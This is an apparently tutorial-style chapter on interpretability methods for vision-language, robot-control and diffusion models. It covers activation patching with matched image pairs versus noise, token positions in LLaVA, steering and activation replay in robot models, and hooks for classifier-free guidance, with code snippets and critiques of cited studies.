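One drawback of noise is that it can put the model in abnormal states, as Zhang and Nanda suspected. They found signs of this in the GPT-2 attention heads that copy a name from earlier in a sentence. On clean prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Swapping two names kept this pattern with the roles reversed, but noise split the attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally direct the copying heads then recovered the full score for the right name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

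The other drawback is that noise removes everything in the picture at once. If a patch restores the answer "brown", it may have restored the cow's colour, or the information that the picture shows a cow, or just activations normal enough for the later layers to work with.

### A good pair and a bad pair

Suppose the question is "What animal is this?" and the clean picture shows a puppy lying on a lawn. A good altered picture shows a goat lying on the same lawn, in the same place and at the same size, while a bad one shows a goat standing on a rocky hillside.

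Let the score be the logit of "puppy" minus the logit of "goat", and suppose that two heads produce it. One responds to the animal's shape and adds 3 for a puppy or −3 for a goat. The other responds to the background and adds 1 for a lawn or −1 for a hillside. The clean score is 3 + 1 = 4. If noise sets both contributions to 0, patching one head at a time gives these recoveries:

| Altered picture | Corrupted score | Recovery, shape head | Recovery, background head |
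|---|---|---|---|
| Goat on the same lawn | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Goat on a hillside | −4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Noise | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Only the good pair isolates the head that distinguishes the animals. The lawn does contribute to the answer "puppy", so the other two results aren't wrong, but they would mislead a researcher studying how the model recognises animals into attributing a quarter of that ability to the background head.

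The two pictures can also be too similar. If the second shows a different breed of dog, the model may answer "dog" both times, and the recovery formula then divides by almost zero. Checking first that the model gives a different, correct answer for each picture helps avoid this. If the patch replaces image vectors, the two animals must also be in the same place, as with a convolutional network. Patching text tokens doesn't require this alignment because the question is the same in both runs.

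### NOTICE: pairs from labelled photographs

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, built a method called NOTICE on such pairs. They found them in three existing datasets by matching labels:

- SVO-Probes labels each photo with a subject, a verb and an object, so "puppy, lying, grass" can be paired with "goat, lying, grass".
- MIT-States shows the same kind of object in different states, such as modern and ancient buildings.
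- Facial Expressions contains small black-and-white photos of faces with seven emotions.

They turned each photo into a question with two choices, such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" To corrupt the text instead of the picture, they replaced both choices with wrong ones of the same token length from another question. They used 500 questions per dataset, all of which BLIP had answered correctly. Under a strict measure that required the exact wording, BLIP was correct on only 16% of SVO-Probes, 45% of MIT-States and 66% of the faces, so the SVO-Probes results describe a small minority of cases.

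Patching BLIP's MLPs pointed to the middle layers with image pairs but only to the last layer with noise, much as in the earlier study. Later layers received the altered picture again in both experiments, so that alone can't explain the late peak, and the noise itself must have changed the result. Golovanevsky and colleagues consider the pairs more reliable, partly because studies of language models also found middle layers important. This is a weak argument because BLIP needn't work like those models. A better reason to trust the pairs is that real photos gave nearly the same pattern as pairs the team made by using the image generator Stable Diffusion to repaint part of a photo.

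They then patched single cross-attention heads and looked for those whose effect was at least two standard deviations above average in every task. BLIP has three:

| Head | Effect appears when researchers alter | What its attention does |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, head 0 | the picture or the text | settles on the object that the word names |
| Layer 5, head 3 | the picture | avoids that object |
| Layer 0, head 11 | the text | avoids a few uninformative patches that otherwise attract most attention |

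The names of these functions (object detection, object suppression and outlier suppression) come from looking at attention maps, which show where a head gets its information but not what the information does. Patching shows that the heads affect the answer. To test whether layer 5, head 3 suppresses objects, a researcher would also have to change its attention to the object's patches and see whether the answer changes.

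In BLIP, single heads changed the logit difference by up to 20% after image corruption and up to 6% after text corruption. Golovanevsky and colleagues take this to suggest that BLIP relies more on the picture. But the two corruptions differ in strength and kind. Replacing the picture reverses the evidence and leaves both choices available, whereas replacing the choices removes the right answer from the question.

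They also tested LLaVA, which has no cross-attention because it puts image and text tokens in one sequence. Both corruptions had similar effects, and the heads that mattered for both mainly suppressed outliers.

### Blank, masked and edited pictures

Other ways of altering the input answer different questions:

| Altered input | Question it can answer | What else may change the result |
|---|---|---|
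| Blank or average image | What can restore the answer when the picture offers no evidence? | All other content is gone too, and the model may guess from the question |
| Picture with the object masked | Does the answer depend on this region? | The model can respond to the hole, and nearby vectors may still describe the object |
| Edited or generated picture | Where does one visual difference have an effect? | Flaws in the image and changes outside the intended region |
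| Pair of simple drawings | The same, with nearly everything else fixed | The model may process drawings differently from photos |
| Same picture, different words | Where does the wording change how the model uses the picture? | The words themselves differ |

Masking needs a control, because removing any part of a picture may lower performance. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) sets the vectors of chosen image regions to zero in LLaVA-NeXT, for pictures that conflict with what the model learned in training. Removing the regions that drove the answer restored many of the model's usual answers, while removing the same number of random regions made little difference. This comparison rules out general damage as the explanation, but it doesn't show which property of those regions mattered.

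Editing a picture changes less, but often more than the researcher intended. In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) made 60 pairs of pictures in which a small edit changes whether an action is safe, such as changing a traffic signal for the question "Can I cross the light now?" In 46 pairs, the generative editing also changed pixels outside the marked region. Even when an edit stays inside that region, the image encoder spreads its effect to other vectors, so patching only the vectors inside the region transfers only part of the difference.

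Drawing the pictures with a program avoids unintended differences between them. *Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used 100 pairs of pictures of black dots on a white background, for instance three dots and five, with the layout otherwise unchanged. However, one of the models tested, Qwen3-VL-8B, counted realistic generated objects correctly 89% of the time and dots only 73% of the time, so results on dots may not apply to photographs.

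Even with a well-matched pair, a patch can be too broad to be informative. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) pairs pictures of objects in unusual colours with normal versions. Replacing the activations at every position in one layer with those from the normal picture's run switches the answer back to the usual colour. When both runs use the same question, the setup guarantees this result, as it would if a researcher replaced every cell of a convolutional layer.

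### Altering the words instead

Changing the words in the question is easier than editing the picture, but it can't show where a model stores what is in the picture. BLIP's image encoder never receives the question, so its 577 vectors are identical in both runs and patching them changes nothing. Patching the picture tokens also changes nothing in language models that place the picture before the question, because earlier tokens can't attend to later ones.

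Changing the words rather than the picture is better for studying how a model uses a picture it has already encoded. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses the same picture of an unusually coloured object in both runs and changes only the instruction, so that the correct answer is either the colour shown or the object's usual colour. Patching between the runs identifies parts of the model that help select whether the answer comes from the picture or from prior knowledge. If the pictures differed in colour instead, patching could also pick out parts involved in perceiving colour.

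Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues compared changes to the picture with changes to the question in three models. The question changes came from 57 pairs of questions about a fixed picture, such as whether one can stand behind or beyond a railing. To patch token by token, they kept only pairs that had the same length after processing and differed in one token. Patching the altered word or image region worked in earlier layers, and patching the last input token worked in later ones. This pattern is more convincing because it held for both kinds of change.

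### When noise and pairs disagree

Other conclusions do depend on the choice of altered input. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, ran both kinds of experiment on Qwen3-VL-4B, in which image and text tokens share one sequence. They wanted to know whether visual information reaches the last token directly from the image tokens or through the question's tokens.

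For the paired test, they used two pictures with different answers. For questions about left and right, the second picture was often a mirror image of the first. They ran the model on one picture, replaced the question's tokens at all layers with those from the run on the other, and counted how often the answer followed the patched text. For the noise test, they replaced the picture with random noise and inserted the question's tokens from a run on the original picture:

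| Task | Pictures | Answer follows the patched text (pairs) | Correct answers (noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise an object | Drawn | 0% | 100% |
| Recognise an object | Photos | 3% | 82% |
| Relate two objects | Drawn | 98% | 100% |
| Relate two objects | Photos | 91% | 95% |
| Locate an object | Drawn | 0% | 100% |
| Locate an object | Photos | 90% | 96% |

For object recognition, a researcher who used only noise would conclude that the question's tokens carry the object's identity to the answer, while one who used only image pairs would conclude that the model ignores those tokens. Salazar and colleagues explain the difference by saying that the question's tokens contain the answer, but the model falls back on them for recognition only when the image tokens offer no competing evidence. Plain black or white pictures led to the same conclusion as noise. Blocking the last token's attention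 to the image also left accuracy almost unchanged, even for recognition, because the model used the route through the question's tokens instead.

The 100% for locating drawn objects reflects only which of the allowed answers scored highest. When all words were considered, the model often gave "center" the highest probability, so the probability of the right answer hardly recovered.

Locating an object used the direct route for drawings and the text route for photographs, so a result from drawings may not hold for photographs. Object recognition relied more on the question's tokens when the prompt listed the possible answers. NOTICE used only two-choice questions, so its results for LLaVA may not hold for an open question such as "What animal is this?"

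Researchers still use noise because it works on any picture and doesn't require a matched one. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds noise to all image tokens in four model families, at a strength that reduces accuracy to chance, and then restores one component at a time. Zhang and Nanda also accept noise where no suitable swap exists. But a component that restores the answer in a noise test may belong to a fallback route that the model doesn't use when it has a normal image. Repeating the test on even a small set of matched pictures would show whether this is the case.

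## LLaVA and robot-control models: choosing the place when one sequence mixes kinds of input

BLIP's cross-attention layers are an obvious place to change how the picture affects the text. LLaVA instead puts the picture and the question in one sequence, with the picture first, and the same layers process both. A hook on one of these layers gives access to the whole sequence, so the researcher has to choose which positions to intervene on. Robot-control models add positions for the robot's state and the movements it should make.

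### Three parts and the places they offer

LLaVA-1.5 consists of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. It cuts an image of 336 by 336 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The connector, a small MLP, converts each patch's vector to the length that the language model uses. The language model, Vicuna, processes the converted vectors, called image tokens, together with the text and produces the answer.

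How far a change spreads depends on where the researcher makes it:

| Place | What a change at one position can affect |
|---|---|
| Encoder layer | All image tokens, because every patch can attend to every other |
| Connector output | One image token, and through it everything after it in the sequence |
| Language model layer | The same position and later ones, from the next layer on |
| Attention weight in the language model | Only what one token takes directly from another at that layer |

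LLaVA-1.5 takes its image vectors from the vision encoder's second-to-last layer. Patching the last layer therefore has no effect on the language model, and recovery is 0 whatever that layer's vectors contain.

The connector's output is usually the most convenient place to remove something from the image, because the encoder has finished mixing information between patches and the language model has not yet processed the result.

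### Which tokens hold an object

If its edges line up with the patches, an object five patches square covers 25 image tokens, about 4% of the picture. Otherwise it overlaps six patches in each direction, or 36 in all. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) and *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) both count every token that the object's outline overlaps by at least one pixel.

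Patching one of the 25 does little. If they all contribute equally to the score, it changes by 4%. If any ten are enough to recognise the object, it doesn't change at all. The following hook replaces all 25 with an average token:

```python
tokens = [24 * row + col               # 25 of the 576 image tokens
          for row in range(8, 13) for col in range(10, 15)]

def remove_object(module, args, output):
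    output = output.clone()
    output[:, tokens] = average_token
    return output

connector = model.model.multi_modal_projector
handle = connector.register_forward_hook(remove_object)
```

The connector normally runs only once per answer, so this hook needs no counter.

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, did this experiment on 4,318 photographs with one small target object each. They kept only photographs in which the model named the object correctly, but not when they covered it with noise, to exclude cases where it could guess from the surroundings. They computed the average token from 50,000 other photographs. The table shows how often replacing tokens turned LLaVA-1.5's correct answers into wrong ones. The last column uses 100 photographs with hand-written questions such as "What is on the bed?"

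| Tokens replaced | Average number | Describe the image | Is the object there? | Specific question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Object and tokens up to two away | 60 | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Most important by gradient | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 250 | 24% | 0% | 17% |

Neo and colleagues summarise this as a drop of over 70% when they remove object-specific tokens, but the drop is that large only when they also remove neighbouring tokens. Removing just the object's own tokens causes a drop of 15 to 33%. The encoder's attention has probably copied some information about the object into nearby tokens, much as later layers spread a visual cue in the classifiers that Wang and Lu studied.

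The random control rules out the number of replaced tokens as the explanation, but it is a weak control because replacing scattered tokens leaves most of every object intact. Replacing a compact block elsewhere in the image would be a stricter test.

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* also reports, for three models, that replacing the object's tokens did more damage than replacing the same number of random or high-gradient tokens. It affected the models' ability to locate the object more than their ability to name it.

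A researcher can also stop the text from attending to an image token instead of replacing the token. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) does this in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Blocking the image tokens with the weakest attention links to the text had little effect, but blocking those with the strongest links considerably lowered performance. The remaining image tokens can still attend to the blocked ones, so the blocked tokens' content may reach the text indirectly. Deleting the tokens prevents this, but it also shifts the positions of all later tokens unless the researcher keeps the original position numbers.

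### When the positions don't match

LLaVA-1.5 always makes 576 image tokens, so the 300th stands for the patch at the same position in every picture. Many newer models adapt the number to the picture. Qwen2-VL, for example, makes one image token for each 28 × 28 pixel area. A picture of 448 × 448 pixels becomes 16 × 16 = 256 tokens, and one 672 pixels wide and 448 high becomes 24 × 16 = 384.

Counting from 0, image token 120 is in row 7, column 8 of the first picture but in row 5, column 0 of the second. The question also starts 128 positions later in the second run. Copying image position 300 from the second run to the same position in the first either overwrites a word with part of the picture, which may not raise an error, or writes past the end of the sequence, which always does.

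Equal lengths don't guarantee a match either. A picture 448 pixels wide and 672 high also has 384 tokens, but they are in rows of 16 instead of 24, so nearly every patch goes to the wrong place even though every array has the right shape.

The easiest solution is to resize all pictures to the same dimensions. If that distorts them too much, a researcher can count the question's positions from the end of the sequence, as long as the wording is the same in both runs. Researchers who experiment on whole groups of tokens, such as all words of the question, don't need to match individual patches.

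InternVL processes both a detailed view and a small version of the whole picture, so the object occupies two separate sets of tokens. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* therefore replaces both sets.

### From the picture to the answer

Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, studied where LLaVA retrieves facts about what a picture shows. For example, they showed it a photograph of Seattle's Space Needle and asked which city the building is in. They first tried adding noise to the image tokens, but with 576 noisy vectors, restoring a few layers no longer recovered the answer clearly enough to locate where the model retrieved the fact.

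They therefore kept the picture and replaced "this building" in the question with "Taj Mahal", so that only the clean question depended on the picture. Restoring MLP outputs from the clean run had the largest effect in layers 1 to 4. In the text-only Vicuna, which answered versions of the questions that named the subject, layers 4 to 7 mattered most. Restoring a single layer was enough to see an effect in LLaVA, while Vicuna required restoring five at once. Questions that combined the picture with a condition in words, such as a film's year, also involved LLaVA's middle layers.

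Basu and colleagues conclude that LLaVA retrieves facts earlier than a text-only model does, but restoring an early layer at the words "this building" may restore only the information that the question refers to the picture. Later layers could then identify the building and retrieve the city. Like other patching experiments that change only the question, this one also can't show what role the image tokens play.

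Their editing experiment is somewhat better evidence for the early layers. They changed the weights of one early MLP layer to correct about 450 wrong answers. The average probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and reached 0.76 when they reworded the questions. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. Editing the middle or later layers worked less well.

Basu and colleagues also measured how much information passes from each image token to the question tokens. In the first attention layer, most of it came from about the last 36 image tokens, which correspond to the bottom row and a half of the picture. They suggest that these tokens summarise the image. Neo and colleagues tested this idea by preventing the last row of image tokens from attending to the others, and LLaVA's accuracy didn't change.

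The two results are compatible. In the first attention layer, the language model hasn't yet summarised anything, so any summary there must come from the encoder. Neo and colleagues blocked attention only in the language model. They also asked the model to identify objects, which may not require the same tokens as recalling a fact.

In another test, Neo and colleagues blocked attention from the object and its neighbours to the last token of the prompt. Blocking it in layers 15 to 24 reduced accuracy to 82% of its original level, and blocking it in every layer reduced it to 67%. Some information about the object therefore reaches the last token directly, but the model kept most of its accuracy without this route. Information may also travel through the question's tokens, as it did in the experiments of Salazar and colleagues.

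Che and colleagues traced a number instead of an object, using their pairs of dot pictures with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They divided the sequence into groups, including the image tokens, the words of the question and the last token of the prompt. At each layer, they replaced one group's activations with those from the run on the other picture and counted how often the answer changed to the other picture's number.

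Before layer 15, patching all the image tokens usually changed the answer. This must happen at the start, because the runs differ only in their image tokens, so the later layers are more informative. From layer 15, the effect of patching the image tokens fell sharply, while the effect of patching the last prompt token rose and peaked at layer 23. Patching the words of the question had almost no effect, so the count seems to go straight from the image tokens to the last token.

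In a test of individual attention heads, 43 of the model's 784 had an effect above the chosen threshold. Patching one group or head at a time can miss information that two of them hold at once. This is most likely in layers 15 to 22, where the handover takes place.

### One task, two circuits

A model can often do the same task on a picture or on text, such as counting the bananas in a photograph or in a list of words. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared the parts of the model that each version uses. They built five pairs of tasks and tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. Like LLaVA, all three combine an encoder with a language model.

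These models have too many MLP units to patch one by one, so the researchers used attribution patching. This method multiplies the difference in an activation between two runs by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. One backward pass computes the gradients for all activations.

The method is approximate because the slope can change between the two activation values. Suppose an activation is 0 in one run and 5 in the other, and the output stays at 0 until the activation passes 3, then rises by 1 for each further unit. The true effect is 2, but the method estimates 0 because the slope at 0 is 0. Averaging the slopes at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 gives 2/5, and multiplying by 5 gives the true effect of 2. Nikankin and colleagues similarly averaged over five points between the two inputs.

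For each task, the researchers took the smallest set of top-scoring attention heads and MLP units that preserved over 80% of the model's performance when everything else was replaced with values from another prompt. The picture and text versions of a task shared only 18% of these components on average. They shared almost none at the positions of the picture or word list. After a correction for chance, the overlap was 12% at the question's positions and 38% at the last token.

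Two circuits with low overlap can still have components that do the same things. Performance hardly changed when the researchers swapped the question parts of the two circuits, or the last-token parts. But swapping the parts that process the picture and the list worked no better than inserting random components.

The last comparison is coarser than the other two. No word in the list corresponds to a particular patch, so Nikankin and colleagues had to switch on each component at every position of the picture or list. This may explain part of the loss.

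They also found that the image tokens became more similar to the matching text in later layers, after much of their information had already passed to other tokens. This suggested an intervention called back-patching. They ran the model once, recorded the image tokens' activations in one to five neighbouring layers in the second half of the model, and wrote them into earlier layers during a second run on the same prompt. The positions match because both runs use the same picture.

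Accuracy on the picture tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about a third of the gap to the text versions. Pixtral's gain of 17.8 points on judging the mood of a scene accounts for about a quarter of the total gain. The researchers tried many pairs of layers and kept the best, which can produce some gain by chance. As a control, they ran the same procedure on the text tasks, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases. Better alignment with text is therefore a plausible explanation, though extra processing probably helps too.

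### Tools that read and tools that change

*From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes VLM-Lens, a toolkit that covers 16 base models and over 30 variants. The researcher lists modules in a settings file, and the toolkit attaches PyTorch hooks, runs the model and saves the outputs in a database. Each model has its own software environment because the models often require conflicting versions of the same libraries.

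VLM-Lens reads activations but doesn't change them. Sheta and colleagues describe hooks that save outputs, but no option to send a changed value back into the run. For an ablation or a patch, a researcher has to write another hook or use another tool. VLM-Lens can still help researchers prepare, since it prints the names of all modules in a model.

Its example experiments train probes on activations averaged over all input tokens. With 576 image tokens and 24 text tokens, the image makes up 96% of that average, so information in the question may be hard to detect. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) avoid a similar imbalance by estimating how an activation affects later ones separately for image, text and template tokens, then weighting the three groups equally. Changing the concepts they found this way could redirect the model's answers to multi-step reasoning questions.

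nnsight can both read and change values in all three parts of LLaVA. Inside a trace, the ablation above becomes one line:

```python
net.model.multi_modal_projector.output[:, tokens] = average_token
```

Sheta and colleagues wrote in 2025 that extending TransformerLens to such models would take substantial engineering. With TransformerBridge, a script that patches the residual stream of a text-only model now needs little change to work on LLaVA. With either tool, the researcher still has to work out which positions belong to the object.

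### Models that control robots

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a vision-language model trained further to control a robot. It receives camera images and an instruction, often with numbers that describe the robot's current state, such as its joint angles. It outputs a movement or a short series of movements.

OpenVLA represents movements with rarely used vocabulary tokens, so it produces actions the same way it produces words. Other models, such as π0.5 and GR00T, have a separate Transformer for movements, called an action expert. The expert starts with random numbers and refines them into a series of movements over several passes, so a hook in it runs several times for each decision.

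In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) steered robots by changing the activations of individual MLP units. Each unit adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. The researchers multiplied these vectors by the unembedding matrix to find which words each one promotes. They then grouped units with related words, such as "fast" or "up", and held their activations at a chosen value. In OpenVLA, they set the activations with a hook on `down_proj`, the last matrix of the MLP.

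In simulation, the robot performed ten household tasks ten times for each setting. Its gripper moved 27.7% farther on average with the "fast" units switched on than with the "slow" units. Changing the "up" units in all layers moved the gripper by 0.098 on the measured axis, compared with 0.086 when only late layers were changed and 0.007 when only early layers were.

The difference between "fast" and "slow" varied across settings, from slightly negative to large. Comparing the two doesn't show how either differs from leaving the model alone, and a longer movement isn't necessarily useful. In a better-controlled test on a physical arm, Häon and colleagues compared steering with no intervention, with extra words in the instruction, and with randomly chosen units. They report that steering could change the speed and height of the arm's movements. They had trained the model on unlabelled recordings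 that mixed slow and fast movements, or low and high ones.

### Replaying one task during another

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded a model's activations during a complete attempt at one task, then wrote them into the same model, step by step, throughout its attempt at another. When the two sequences had different lengths, they overwrote only the 50 positions for movements and left the image and instruction tokens alone.

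They tested five VLAs, including OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs movements as numbers. The first column of results gives the share of steps in which the robot's movement was closer to the recorded task than to the current one:

| Model | Follows the recorded task | Completes the current task |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 0.0% |
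| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 0.0% |

These shares exclude steps where the movement was about equally close to both tasks. Such steps were rare for π0.5 but made up 60% of the total for X-VLA. The measure also matters for GR00T, which followed the recorded task in only 6.7% of cases when the researchers compared the gripper's velocity instead.

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a physical arm. The arm switched to the recorded task in 26 of 26 attempts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never did so without the intervention, and random vectors of the same size caused one switch in 48 attempts. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm went to the recorded position in all 50 attempts, even if nothing was there.

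They conclude that the model stores movements tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why VLAs often fail when someone moves an object slightly. But the choice of place weakens the argument. The experiment on π0.5 overwrote layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer expert, at all 50 movement positions. If the numbering starts at 0, as it does elsewhere in the paper, these are the last two layers. Little remains after them except the conversion into movements, so the current picture can hardly affect the result. On the physical arm, the researchers also reused the random starting numbers from the recording, so the arm received almost the whole calculation of the old movement and would go to the old position.

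Without the intervention, the arm moved to the object's new position. The late activations therefore encode a movement to a fixed place, but the model computed that place from the current image in this test.

Interventions further from the output are more informative. In SmolVLA, replacing activations in the action expert made the robot follow the recorded task in 78.6% of cases, compared with 25.6% for the vision-language part. Replacements in the expert usually sent the arm to a wrong location, while those in the vision-language part usually made it stall. In four of the five models, editing the vision-language part at the instruction's positions could restore the right goal when there was no instruction. These results support the view that the vision-language part selects the goal and the expert, in models that have one, produces the movement.

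### Averaging over movements

Grant and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the activations at the movement positions. In π0.5, the 50 positions stand for 50 successive movements. If the values at three positions are 1, 2 and 3, averaging turns them all into 2 and removes the difference between reaching, gripping and letting go. The researchers compared autoencoders that processed each position separately with ones that processed the average, and wrote the result back into the model. The share of tasks completed was:

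| Model | Separate positions | Average |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 66% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |

Averaging destroyed information that π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT needed to act, but did not harm the other three models. OpenVLA-OFT no longer failed when the researchers added the result to the activations as a residual instead of replacing the activations, presumably because this preserved the differences between positions.

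For π0.5, the averaged version reproduced its input with an error of at most 5%, yet the robot nearly always failed. The autoencoder's accuracy could not be used to predict this failure, because an autoencoder can reproduce an average very well even after the averaging has removed information the robot needs.

### Why a single step isn't enough

Unlike an answer to a question about a photograph, a robot's movement changes what the camera shows next, and therefore the model's next input. Researchers call this a closed loop. An intervention's effect on one movement may disappear or grow in the following steps.

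Suppose an intervention shifts the gripper by 1 millimetre at every step, and the model's response multiplies the existing error by g before the next shift:

error(t+1) = g × error(t) + 1

| Response to the existing error | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Halves it (g = 0.5) | 2 mm | 2 mm |
| Leaves it unchanged (g = 1) | 10 mm | 100 mm |
| Increases it by 5% (g = 1.05) | 13 mm | 2.6 m |

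The intervention's effect on the first movement is the same whether the robot then corrects the error, misses the object or hits something, so only running the whole episode shows which happens. A large change to one movement can be harmless if the robot has time to recover.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) took 10,000 single steps from recorded demonstrations of ten simulated tasks and altered the instruction in five ways: using a synonym, using a more general word, reversing a direction, naming an object that wasn't there, and deleting the instruction. They then patched clean activations into the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 and measured how close the predicted movement at each step was to the demonstration.

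Both models reacted most strongly to reversed directions, strongly to missing instructions, and comparatively little to general words and absent objects. In GR00T, the effects were mainly in early cross-attention layers. By default, only every fourth layer of its expert attends to the instruction, and the effects recurred at similar intervals. In π0.5, the effects appeared in the first layers and some later ones. Attribution patching gave nearly the same results as activation patching for GR00T but not for π0.5, so researchers need to check the approximation for each model.

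Wulff and Cangelosi point out that their measure shows whether language affects a movement, not whether the model interprets the language correctly. The camera image at each step also comes from a successful demonstration, so even if the altered instruction would have sent the robot towards the wrong object, the next image still shows it on the right path.

Testing whole episodes can give a different ranking from testing single steps. On long tasks, Grant and colleagues found that GR00T N1.5 succeeded 83% of the time with the right instruction, 67% with no instruction and 47% with an instruction naming the wrong object. In the single-step test, a missing instruction had a stronger effect than a wrong one. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different versions of GR00T and the wrong object may have been in the scene, where the robot could fetch it.

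Replacing activations throughout an episode also creates an alignment problem. At step 40, for example, the robot may be gripping an object in the recording but still reaching for one in the current task. When Grant and colleagues repeated their experiment with the phases of movement aligned, the robot still followed the recorded task 94.4% of the time.

Agents in games show the same gap between giving a single answer and completing a task. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B by reinforcement learning in four environments, including Sokoban. Its success rate in Sokoban rose from 13% to 80%, and its later layers gave slightly more attention to image tokens. The researchers then added a constant to the untrained model's attention scores for those tokens. This reproduced part of the trained model's improvement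 on questions about still images, such as how many boxes there are. They didn't test whether the change also helped the untrained model solve more puzzles when playing.

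## Text-to-image diffusion: a convolutional network run many times

Text-to-image diffusion models start with random numbers and refine them into a picture over repeated passes. The action experts of some robot-control models work the same way, usually with fewer passes. In Stable Diffusion and related models, each pass runs a convolutional network that also takes text as input. Intervening on such a model therefore means handling spatial positions, repeated calls and two kinds of input at the same time.

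### From noise to a picture

During training, the software mixes a picture x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √α_t x₀ + √(1 − α_t) ε

The network learns to predict ε from the mixture, the caption and the step t. Suppose α_t is 0.64, one value in the picture is 2, and its noise is −1. The mixture is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 1. If the network correctly predicts −1, the software can recover the original value as (1 + 0.6) / 0.8 = 2.

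To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise. The network's first predictions are rough, so the software removes only part of the predicted noise and runs the network again on the result. MMagic's *Stable Diffusion*, the documentation of one image-generation toolkit, lists a default of 50 steps. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed picture (4 channels of 64 by 64 numbers), and a separate decoder turns the final result into pixels.

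The network is a U-Net. Its first half shrinks the grid in stages, and its second half enlarges it again. Long skip connections carry activations from each stage of the first half to the matching stage of the second, so fine detail can bypass the middle. Cross-attention layers between the convolutions pass information from the prompt's words to each grid cell, whereas in BLIP information passes from the picture to each word.

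An intervention must therefore specify a layer, a region of the grid and a denoising step, and also a text token if it concerns one word of the prompt. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) counts 70 layers in Stable Diffusion's U-Net, which makes 3,500 layer outputs over 50 steps. Interventions can also target the text encoder and the decoder. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that covers all these parts and attributes the lack of shared tools to this variety.

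### Two halves of one batch

At each step, the software usually computes one prediction with the prompt, ε_c, and one without it, ε_u. It then exaggerates the difference, a method called classifier-free guidance:

ε̂ = ε_u + w(ε_c − ε_u)

A common value for w is 7.5. RBLN's *Stable Diffusion*, a chip maker's documentation, warns that any value above 1 doubles the U-Net's batch. Fifty steps for one picture are then 50 calls on a batch of two. The following hook adds a direction to the top right quarter of the U-Net's middle block during steps 10 to 19, counted from 0, and only in the half with the prompt:

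```python
step = 0

def steer(module, args, output):
    global step
    if 10 <= step < 20:
        output = output.clone()
        half = len(output) // 2        # the prompt's rows come second
        output[half:, :, :4, 4:] += direction[:, None, None]
    step += 1
    return output

handle = pipe.unet.mid_block.register_forward_hook(steer)
noise = torch.Generator().manual_seed(0)
image = pipe(prompt, generator=noise).images[0]
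handle.remove()
```

Without `half`, the hook would change both predictions. Suppose the edit shifts a prediction by d. With w = 7.5, the guided result changes as follows:

| Where the researcher adds the direction | Change in ε̂ |
|---|---|
| Both halves | d |
| Only the half with the prompt | 7.5d |
| Added with the prompt, subtracted without it | 14d |

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) encountered this in *One-Step is Enough* when they added a "tiger texture" direction to SDXL, a larger relative of Stable Diffusion. Adding it to both halves had no visible effect, even at twice the strength they used in the other tests. Adding it only to the half with the prompt worked, and also subtracting it from the other half worked best. They write that the two effects inhibit each other. Judging by the formula, some of the edit's effect seems to remain, but without the amplification that the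 prompt receives.

A patch that copies the same activations into both halves makes the two predictions more alike, which weakens the guidance.

The count isn't always 50 either, because some samplers call the network more than once per step, and some pipelines make two separate calls instead of doubling the batch. It is worth printing the batch size and the number of calls before the first experiment.

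### Why the noise must stay the same

The starting noise influences the layout of the picture. If a researcher runs the prompt "a dog in a park" twice with different noise, the dog may stand on the left in one picture and lie on the right in the other. An intervention made in only one of these runs would seem to have moved the dog. Both runs must start from the same noise so that only the intervention differs.

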